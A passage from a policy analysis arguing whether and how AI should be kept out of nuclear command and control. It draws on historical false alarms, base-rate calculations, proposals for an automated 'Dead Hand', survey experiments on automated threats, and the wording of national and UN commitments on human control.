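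5. Nobody can therefore obtain the evidence that a case-by-case test demands, such as representative test data, an agreed way to score the answers, or a realistic trial with the people who would review them.

A ban follows if one also accepts that a tool whose errors could kill millions should stay out of nuclear command and control until somebody shows that it is safe. The ban would be permanent because better software would not fix the shortage of examples. Engineers can collect missing winter images the next winter, but they could get examples of nuclear attacks only from a nuclear war, and even then they would have just a few.

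However, steps two to four describe particular tasks rather than nuclear command as a whole. Nuclear-armed states have decades of maintenance records, for example, and a mechanic may have a week to check a forecast based on them. Defenders of the exclusion therefore have to apply the argument to one function at a time, or find another reason to exclude every function.

### Why a fixed rule might beat good judgment

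One such reason is that the risk of approving a dangerous tool grows with each decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government considers 20 proposals for AI in nuclear command over ten years, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and winning approval anyway. The chance that at least one dangerous tool is approved is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). If fear of a rival makes assessors twice as likely to make this mistake, the chance rises to about 88 per cent.

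Competitive pressure is likely to push officials toward approving AI tools. An official who blocks a tool has to explain the decision as soon as a rival is reported to have something similar, while one who approves it may never have to explain anything, because the tool's worst failure could take decades to appear. The Pentagon's January memorandum already treats testing as a possible obstacle to speed. A fixed rule lets officials refuse without having to win the argument again each time.

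The rule also keeps out any good tools among the 20, and a frightened government can repeal a rule much as it can approve a bad proposal. So the case for a rule depends on the harm one mistake could do. If a maintenance tool is bad, the air force can withdraw it and inspect the missiles by hand, and the other 19 approvals may well have been worth it, but no benefit from those approvals could make up for a tool that contributed to a mistaken launch.

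### Three false alarms

The historical record has no AI-caused nuclear launches, but it has several occasions when warning systems wrongly indicated an attack.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the rising moon. Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the designers had not considered this problem and that it came to light only when the system was in use. Engineers fixed it within a few weeks.

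Accounts of the reaction at NORAD, which received the warning, range from a calm check to near panic. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports that an officer named Slemon asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not attack while their leader was there. The story comes from a popular history site and deserves some caution, but Khrushchev's location is a good example of evidence that no radar could have supplied.

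The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. At about three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski gave this account to Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, and it appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

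By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that some people doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that the radar sites reported no attack. Not everyone can have shared those doubts. Another National Security Archive release puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400 and says that NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way.

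Many accounts, including Wright's, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive disputes this. According to its documents, software was simulating a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers, and the output somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The third alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The satellite system indicated a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected a real attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The usual explanation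 is that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe a period of high tension in which the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, so calm relations cannot have helped Petrov as they had helped the Americans in 1979. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command, but in other accounts he reported it as a false alarm. Either way, he made a good decision under great stress. The popular claim that he saved the world assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a warning alone, and it is far from clear that they would have.

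### What the alarms prove

All three alarms had causes that the designers had not guarded against, and in each case people used information from outside the system that raised the alarm. But reasoning that worked in one case could have failed in another. Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles were too few for a real attack. An officer who applied the same test in 1979, with 1,400 missiles on the screen, would have concluded that war had begun.

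None of the alarms involved a learned model, so they are not direct evidence of how one would behave. Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI which combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. This depends on which data the model receives. If it read the data on NORAD's displays, Lin is probably right. If it received separate data straight from the radars, it might have detected before the officers did that the radars contradicted the displays. A general-purpose model of 2026 could also look up whether the other side's leader was in New York, but nobody could know beforehand that it would do so during an alarm.

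The alarms also do not prove that people are reliable. After the failures of 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would stop any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan has criticised that confidence, arguing that officials might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. The record is too short to settle the matter, since even if people made the fatal mistake in one alarm out of five, six alarms in a row would end safely about a quarter of the time (0.8^6). The record may also be biased towards safe outcomes, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

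### How rarely a system would have to be wrong

The base-rate formula that applies to tanks in a valley also applies to warnings of nuclear attack, with a much lower base rate. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a real attack and *f* the number of false alarms that reach decision-makers each year. If the system detects every real attack, the share of alarms that are real is roughly

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

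Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, and decision-makers receive one false alarm a year. About 1 in 10,000 alarms would then be real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, false alarms would have to be as rare as attacks, occurring once every 10,000 years.

Proving that a system is that good would take even longer. If the true rate were one false alarm per 10,000 years, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*T*/10,000), which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about 30,000. An assessor who wanted 95 per cent confidence would therefore need about 30,000 years without a false alarm, with the system unchanged throughout.

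Even odds are also a very low standard for starting a nuclear war. A leader who considered a mistaken launch 99 times as bad as failing to launch under a real attack would want 99 per cent certainty that an attack was real. That certainty would require no more than about one false alarm in a million years, and demonstrating such a low rate would take around three million years without a false alarm.

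Both of the starting figures are invented. One false alarm a year may be too many for today's systems, but it is not outlandish by historical standards. In just over eight months from October 1979, the American system produced at least six warnings or emergency conferences:

- On 3 October 1979, a warning system indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The false alarm left Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.
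- The simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens on 9 November.
- In March 1980, the predicted path of a real Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that the emergency conference ended five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.
- False alerts followed on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The Pentagon blamed the June alerts on a faulty 46-cent chip, which put the digit 2 in messages that should have shown zero missiles.

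Not all of these warnings reached a senior leader, and nobody outside government knows the current rate.

The annual chance of attack could also be much higher than 1 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 100, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within 70 years. Even then, if there were one false alarm a year, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. Showing that an alarm was as likely to be real as false would still take about 300 years without an alarm, which is too long to wait.

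### What the calculation leaves out

An attack is more likely in a crisis, which makes an alarm more credible. If the chance of attack in a given week were 1 in 100, and false alarms still came about once a year, an alarm that week would be real about one time in three. However, crises also bring exercises, dispersing forces and test launches that a system could misread. If false alarms became four times as common, an alarm would be real only about one time in nine.

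Independent sensors help much more and are the best technical answer to the calculation. If a second kind of sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 were added to the original figures, a confirmed alarm would be real about 9 per cent of the time. With a third sensor just as good and fully independent of the others, the figure would be about 99 per cent. About 3,000 trials without an error would give reasonable confidence in each added sensor, so checking them would not take 30,000 years.

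That result holds only if the sensors fail independently. If a shared fault caused false alarms in all three at once, even once a century, only about 1 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal such a fault, which could come from a single model that interprets all the data.

Engineers should use simulation to find faults, but it cannot replace the long wait. A computer can simulate 30,000 years overnight, with storms, satellite failures and test launches, but the simulation contains only the causes of false alarms that somebody thought to include. In 1960, those would not have included the rising moon, which an early-warning radar mistook for a missile attack that year. Simulations can also cause false alarms, as in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays.

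The calculation also poses a problem for defenders of the exclusion, because it applies to people and older electronics as much as to AI. If an alarm is nearly always false, nobody should launch because of one, whether a person or a machine assesses it. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that in 1979 Odom himself objected to plans for launching missiles under attack because warning systems were "just not good enough". Wright proposes that the United States stop planning to launch on warning. By his 2015 figures, losing every land-based missile would still leave about 1,050 warheads on submarines for retaliation.

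This remedy would reduce the danger from false alarms whether or not AI was involved. It would also weaken the argument for excluding AI, because a government that intended to wait would have hours to check a tool's output. But as long as a state keeps the option of launching on warning, it has good reason to exclude any software that could make a false alarm more convincing.

### Lin's case for weighing specific uses

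Lin thinks the question of whether to allow AI in nuclear command is too broad to answer. He finds the use of AI absurd at one extreme, the launch decision, while nobody objects to the other, a word processor that completes a typist's words. He sees several possible uses between these extremes, including predictive maintenance, planning a cruise missile's route before a conflict, combining data from air-defence sensors and offering options to commanders.

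He gives six signs that a use is less risky:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies are developing something similar for civilian use;
- people have time to review the output;
- the output can be compared with a clear right answer;
- the rest of the system would work without the AI;
- some independent mechanism could prevent the worst results of a failure.

Lin does not combine these into a score because he thinks they measure different things. A use makes more sense the more of them it has.

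Lin thinks AI could even strengthen human control over nuclear weapons. The United States continuously evaluates the people who work with these weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or drug misuse. AI software could help find the cases that deserve a closer look, or check a person's identity from the way they walk. Wrongly flagging an employee could be unfair, but there would be time to correct the mistake. A total ban would give up these benefits without making a mistaken launch any less likely.

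This objection is strong against a total ban but weaker against a narrower one. Judging whether an attack is under way has major consequences and no close civilian equivalent, and it leaves only minutes for review. The right answer may become clear only when the missiles land or fail to. Lin's criteria therefore rule out many of the uses that the argument from missing evidence rules out. Defenders of a fixed rule would add that governments will apply the criteria to their own projects, in secret and under pressure from rivals. An official who wants a tool can always find one or two of the six signs in its favour.

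Lin also doubts that keeping a human in the loop is enough. If a fully automated chain ran from sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation, the national leader would have no other information to base a decision on. So even someone who accepts Lin's case for specific uses has reason to keep AI out of most of that chain.

### Better warning and more time

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that people already make dangerous decisions with too little time and poor information, and that faster software could sort out conflicting signals and give the president more time to think. In a 2024 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre wrote that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but that misuse could be disastrous. They wanted systems that combine the speed of machines with the flexibility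 of human judgment and avoid automation bias.

Few people would object to a system that achieved all of this, but it is hard to know beforehand that a system will, because fewer false alarms do not always mean less danger. Suppose AI cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years. If officers stayed as sceptical as before, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall tenfold. But if the system's good record made them 20 times as likely to believe a false alarm, the risk would double. Nobody can measure that change realistically, because participants in an exercise know that no missiles are coming.

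A tool that could flag reasons to doubt an alarm but never confirm an attack would be easier to defend. It might flag that the moon was rising in the radar's field of view, or that the data matched a stored exercise. Engineers could test it on recorded false alarms. It could wrongly cast doubt on a real attack, and an enemy might try to make it do so, but a state with submarines at sea could still retaliate later. Such a state would be accepting the risk of doubting a real attack in order to avoid the much worse error of launching on a false alarm. The tool would suit a country with vulnerable forces less well, because a missed warning could leave it unable to retaliate.

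### An automated American response

The proposal that conflicts most directly with excluding AI from nuclear command and control comes from two American deterrence specialists. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with six minutes or less to decide. They see drawbacks in three other remedies: building forces that could survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent, and putting rivals under the same time pressure. They propose an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

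They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same assessment each time, and people would step in if they did not.

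Lowther and McGiffin identify a real weakness in the present system. They say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president could face this decision for the first time during an actual attack. Thinking it through beforehand seems wiser than improvising. They admit that AI has many failures and cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way software learned the board game Go.

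They deny that their system would give AI the authority to decide, since the president would already have chosen the response. But in automatic mode, the software would determine whether the country was under attack, which warning systems got wrong in 1960, 1979 and 1983. Requiring several algorithms to agree would protect against a flaw in one of them, but not if all of them received the same simulated missile data. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed entrusting a computer with the launch decision, but automatic mode comes very close. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College harshly criticised the 2019 plan, largely because removing people could lead to an accidental launch.

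The choices could also go out of date. A response that a president selected during a calm period might be wrong three years later, after a change of government in the attacking country or a recent ceasefire offer. The system would look for the closest match among its scenarios, which could still be a poor match for an unforeseen event.

A president could rehearse and discuss options in peacetime without giving software any authority to launch. Forces that can survive an attack, the first remedy Lowther and McGiffin list, would also remove much of the need for speed. They would not fully address the worry that an attack might kill the leaders or cut their communications. Britain's sealed letters to submarine captains are one way to address that problem without relying on a computer's assessment.

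### Automation as a threat

Many of the risks listed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), such as miscalculation by machines and AI-induced accidents, come from AI that goes wrong. Automation could also be dangerous when it works as its owner intends.

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Strategists compare such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader could make a nuclear threat more believable in a similar way, by handing the launch decision to a computer, and tested the idea in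 three survey experiments.

Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

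The first study, in September 2023, had 800 British participants, each of whom read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They also put the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Among them, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of each group supported military action.

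The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and removed the sentences that stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British parliament. Because the group was small, each member judged both versions, in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Yet the members put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and did not rate accidents as significantly more likely under automation.

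The parliamentary result is odd because, in theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but the study didn't test either. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarises the research as showing that automation made threats more credible. That passage doesn't separate the public from the politicians, and for the politicians the evidence supports only a greater willingness to back down.

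A nine-point difference among 117 people is about ten or eleven respondents, and seeing both versions may have encouraged them to give different answers to each. A real leader would also face a major obstacle that the scenario removes, which is convincing an adversary that the automatic system exists and is switched on. The adversary might well suspect a hidden off switch. The experiments therefore show that automation could make a nuclear threat more effective under favourable conditions, but not how often a real government would give way.

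That is still enough to tempt a leader, though Schwartz and Horowitz say that states should not build such systems. The finding also gives supporters of a ban a reason that does not depend on the software's error rate. Even a perfectly reliable launch system could help an aggressor keep conquered territory, and if both sides installed one, neither could back down. But the same finding makes a ban harder to sustain, because the states most interested in coercion would gain the most from breaking it.

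### Where the argument holds

The argument from missing evidence applies to the six functions with very different force:

| Function | Real cases to test on | Time to review an output | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Many | Days or weeks | Weak |
| Communications routing | Many in peacetime, few from a damaged network | Almost none during an attack | Weak for finding a path, strong for authenticating orders |
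| Sensor-level detection | Missile tests and space launches | Seconds or minutes | Moderate |
| Attack assessment | No real nuclear attack | Minutes | Strong |
| Generation of strike options | No nuclear exchange | Minutes in a crisis, months in peacetime | Strong in a crisis, moderate in peacetime |
| Launch decision | No comparable decision | None if automated | Very strong |

Sensor-level detection, such as labeling a heat source as a rocket, is easy to confuse with attack assessment, which means judging whether the rocket is the start of a war. States test missiles and launch satellites regularly, so engineers have real rocket flames to train and test a detector on, but they have no examples of a nuclear attack. An attack-assessment model therefore cannot meet an ordinary data check, whereas a detector can, as long as officers receive its label separately from the radar evidence.

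Whether to rule out AI for preparing strike options depends mainly on when the software is used. In peacetime, planners can spend months checking a proposed flight path or looking for an option the software left out, but nobody would have time to do that during an attack.

The case for excluding AI from the launch decision rests partly on missing evidence and partly on the risk that automation could be used for coercion. The case for excluding it from attack assessment is nearly as strong as long as states keep the option of launching on warning, though tools that can only cast doubt on an alarm may be an exception.

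The argument gives almost no support to a ban on AI in maintenance. Anyone who wants one has to argue that a partial ban would not last, perhaps because the same supplier and data links would soon carry software into planning and warning. That is a reasonable worry, given how far Project Maven spread beyond its first task. Whether it justifies giving up useful maintenance software depends on whether states can define a narrower ban clearly enough to keep to it.

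## Wording a nuclear prohibition and checking compliance

Most nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, lists statements by seven of the nine (all but Israel and North Korea) in its fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. None of the seven has promised to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, as the ICRC asks. Their promises also differ in which actions they reserve for people, so a government could keep some of them while letting software do most of the work leading up to a launch order.

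### The competing wordings

The ICRC has the broadest wording, saying in Recommendation 9 that AI decision-support systems must "never be incorporated" into nuclear-weapon command-and-control systems. Its recommendations do not bind states. The ICRC also wrote in its 2025 working paper that it is "extremely doubtful" that any use of nuclear weapons could comply with international humanitarian law. A government that rejects that view can still accept the exclusion, because the danger of a false alarm is the same whether or not nuclear weapons are lawful.

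France, Britain and the United States made a narrower promise in August 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This is a political commitment without treaty force. A 2024 summit on responsible military AI in South Korea used almost the same words in its outcome document, which Pakistan also endorsed.

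The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that a leader receives. But the three states promised only to keep people involved, which still allows them to use software. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That is compatible with the promise as long as officers take part. The promise also doesn't specify which actions are "critical", so each government can decide.

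The United States has put the same idea into several documents. In October 2024 the White House issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from these critical actions. It is uncertain whether the framework still applies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order it stemmed from, but this did not automatically cancel documents written under the order.

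The Trump administration has kept the underlying policy. In May 2026 it told the next NPT review conference that it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This version omits the words "all actions critical to". It could be broader than the 2022 promise, because it no longer applies only to critical actions, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

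In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a president's decision on nuclear use. This is the only one of these texts that a legislature has enacted, but it is a statement of policy, not a ban with penalties. The passage on human actions covers only execution, so software could assess an attack and draft the response options without breaching it.

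The shortest wording comes from Presidents Biden and Xi, who in November 2024 affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is a joint political statement, and Biden has since left office. It matters mainly because China accepted it together with a rival. China went a little further on its own in a November 2025 white paper, calling for human control of all relevant weapons systems.

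Russia had made no similar statement when Saltini studied the question in 2023, but in its 2026 report to the NPT conference it claims a "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons. India told the UN's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over such decisions. Russia has objected to that phrase in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it.

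### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico and five other states brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in October 2025. The resulting resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Despite the word "demands", the General Assembly cannot bind states on such matters. The resolution accepts that some systems will contain AI, so its supporters asked for much less than the ICRC did.

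The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although most had already promised some form of human control.

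France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, gives one reason for the three allies' vote, which is that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their 2022 promise. The complaint has some basis, since the resolution mentions opportunities mainly in connection with disarmament. But Australia, which also wanted more on the opportunities, voted for the resolution. The three allies may also have objected, without saying so, to the resolution's demand for control and oversight over whole systems, because their own promise covers only the actions they consider critical.

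Russia's objection was more fundamental. Its delegate called the resolution premature because states do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). He also wanted the issue discussed mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia is right that the terms are vague, but states often settle definitions by negotiating a text, and a government that insists on agreeing definitions first can postpone any commitment indefinitely.

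Several states that did not oppose the resolution also had doubts about it. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not explain what human control requires in the nuclear field, or how follow-up work should proceed. It also thought that one paragraph confused general digital risks, such as intrusion, with problems specific to AI. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

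Zimbabwe (2025) explained that its vote for human control was not a licence for any use of nuclear weapons. The resolution addresses this concern by repeating that its demand applies "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons.

By then, the United States had hardened its position on military AI in general. It voted for a broader resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, arguing that the 2025 resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). That resolution passed anyway and led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. The talks were the first UN gathering on military AI (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*), but they were an informal exchange of views, not a negotiation.

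The NPT conference was the best chance to make the national promises a joint one, because all five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty. It ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI. In December, 75 states at a review conference of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. ETV Bharat reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The states most willing to restrict AI in nuclear command therefore have no nuclear command systems of their own.

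### What each wording would forbid

The table below applies five of these wordings to the six functions, from maintenance to launch. For the first five functions, it assumes that software does the work while people oversee it or receive its output. For launch, it assumes that software decides to launch without instruction from a leader. None of the texts lists these functions, so the entries are interpretations.

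| Function | ICRC | France, UK and US, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | US statute | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Communications routing | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted |
| Sensor-level detection | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Attack assessment | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
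| Generation of strike options | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Launch decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The American framework of 2024 and the American statement of 2026 would give much the same answers as the 2022 commitment.

All five wordings rule out a machine that decides on its own to start a nuclear war, which no state is known to want. Only the ICRC's keeps AI out of attack assessment, where the case for excluding it is nearly as strong as it is for the launch decision. The 2022 commitment and the UN resolution require people to take part in the assessment or oversee it, but an officer who has two minutes and sees only one model's output would meet that requirement with no way to discover that the model is wrong.

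The ICRC's wording, by contrast, risks prohibiting too much. American doctrine includes monitoring sensors and managing forces, including their maintenance, among the functions of nuclear command and control. If a government combined that definition with the ICRC's "never", it would have to give up software that predicts which missile parts will fail. If it also counted rule-based programs as AI, as Mishra and Reiner do, it would have to remove filters that early-warning systems have used since the Cold War, which could make false alarms more common.

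The ICRC presumably does not want that result, but it leaves the key terms undefined, so a government could claim to comply by choosing a narrow definition of "AI" or "command and control". The wording also covers only decision-support tools, which the ICRC distinguishes from systems that fire missiles by themselves. The table treats such systems as forbidden because the ICRC would obviously reject them, but a treaty would need to prohibit them explicitly.

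### Two systems that could slip through

Promises about the launch decision may still leave room for an automated launch. In the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, software carries out a response that the president chose in advance. A supporter could argue that this satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi, because a human made the decision, perhaps two years earlier. The same argument might work against the UN resolution, since the software would apply an existing decision rather than initiate one.

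The 2022 commitment and the American statute are more useful here. In the automatic mode, software would identify the attack and execute the response, and the 2022 commitment requires human control and involvement for both. It would also be hard to find the "positive human actions" in execution that the statute calls for.

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, might satisfy all four wordings, because leaders reportedly had to switch it on and officers had to fire its command rockets. The wordings require a person to act without requiring that person to have independent evidence.

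None of the texts clearly covers AI outside the nuclear system either, such as a language model that an analyst uses for a report that later reaches a nuclear planner. Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule would help close this gap, but it would have to apply to intelligence agencies as well.

### A narrower rule

A rule that followed the argument for exclusion more closely might read like this:

*No learned model may judge whether a nuclear attack is under way, recommend a nuclear response during a crisis, or authorise or carry out a launch, including one that a leader approved in advance. A learned model may label data from one kind of sensor only if officers also receive evidence from another kind that no such model has processed.*

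The term "learned model" does not cover the rule-based filters already in service. The phrase about advance approval would rule out the automatic mode but not Britain's sealed letters to submarine captains, because people carry those out. The second sentence protects the independence of the sensors. Maintenance software and peacetime planning tools could still be assessed case by case.

This wording doesn't define when a crisis begins, and a government has a reason to declare one late. It could also forbid a tool that only flags reasons to doubt an alarm, unless the drafters made an exception. Defenders of a total ban would add that officials could argue over every exception.

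Compliance with a total ban would also be easier to check, because any learned model in the system would be a violation. Under the narrower rule, an inspector would have to work out what the model was for, and a model that labels heat sources could look much like one that assesses attacks.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Software can't be verified by the methods used for nuclear weapons, such as photographing missile silos from satellites, counting warheads or cutting up bombers. A computer running a learned model looks the same from outside as one running an ordinary program, and technicians can switch between the two programs in minutes, so an inspector who finds nothing forbidden one day learns little about what will be running the next.

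The number of systems makes compliance harder to check. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear command systems, about as many as the US Air Force alone has, and hides a forbidden model in one of them. Inspectors who examine ten systems at random each year have a 90 per cent chance of missing it in any given year. Even if the state never moved the model, they would have about a 48 per cent chance of not finding it in seven years (0.9^7). If the state has a day's notice of each visit, it can remove the model and put it back afterwards.

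Better access would help inspectors check compliance, but no nuclear-armed state is likely to grant it. An enemy could use detailed knowledge of a warning system to blind or deceive it, and an intruder could use knowledge of the communications to block a launch order. A state that followed the rule would have as much reason to refuse inspectors as one that broke it, so a refusal would not show that a state had broken the rule.

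Inspectors could use cryptography to check part of a state's compliance without reading its code. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of software, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single instruction. A state could hand over the hashes of its approved software, and inspectors could later check that a machine was still running the same version. But the hash would not show whether the approved version contained a forbidden model. Inspectors would also have to trust the device that calculated it and know that they had seen every relevant machine.

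AI could help verify some agreements, as several states suggested in submissions summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). For instance, it could search satellite images for undeclared launchers, but those images would not show what software the launchers' commanders were using. Negotiators would also have little to build on, because New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired earlier in 2026.

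A state may also falsely deny having an automatic system to look responsible, or falsely claim to have one to frighten an opponent. Outsiders are still unsure how Perimeter works more than 40 years after it went on duty, and Medvedev could use its reputation in a quarrel without having to prove anything.

However, the second kind of lie is easier to deter than the first. A secret automatic system cannot coerce an opponent who doesn't know about it. A government that wants the advantage measured by Schwartz and Horowitz therefore has to announce its system, which means admitting that it broke its promise. Other states can respond to the announcement without finding out whether the system exists. A prohibition should therefore cover the threat to automate a launch as well as the system itself.

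### Proposals that do not depend on full inspection

According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing in July 2026 how to put the principle of human control into practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn this broad principle into operational safeguards. Several kinds of safeguard are possible, and they differ mainly in how much a state gains by adopting one that its rivals may ignore.

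**Declarations** are the easiest measure to adopt. The UN resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and, where security allows, to tell other states how they implement them. A useful declaration would define AI, name the functions from which the state excludes it, and describe what an officer must check before passing on a warning. Another sentence about a human in the loop would add little. Rivals could not confirm everything in a declaration, but they could compare it with budgets, exercises and the testimony of commanders. They could see a contradiction, for example, if a state declared that it kept learned models out of attack assessment and then advertised for a supplier of one.

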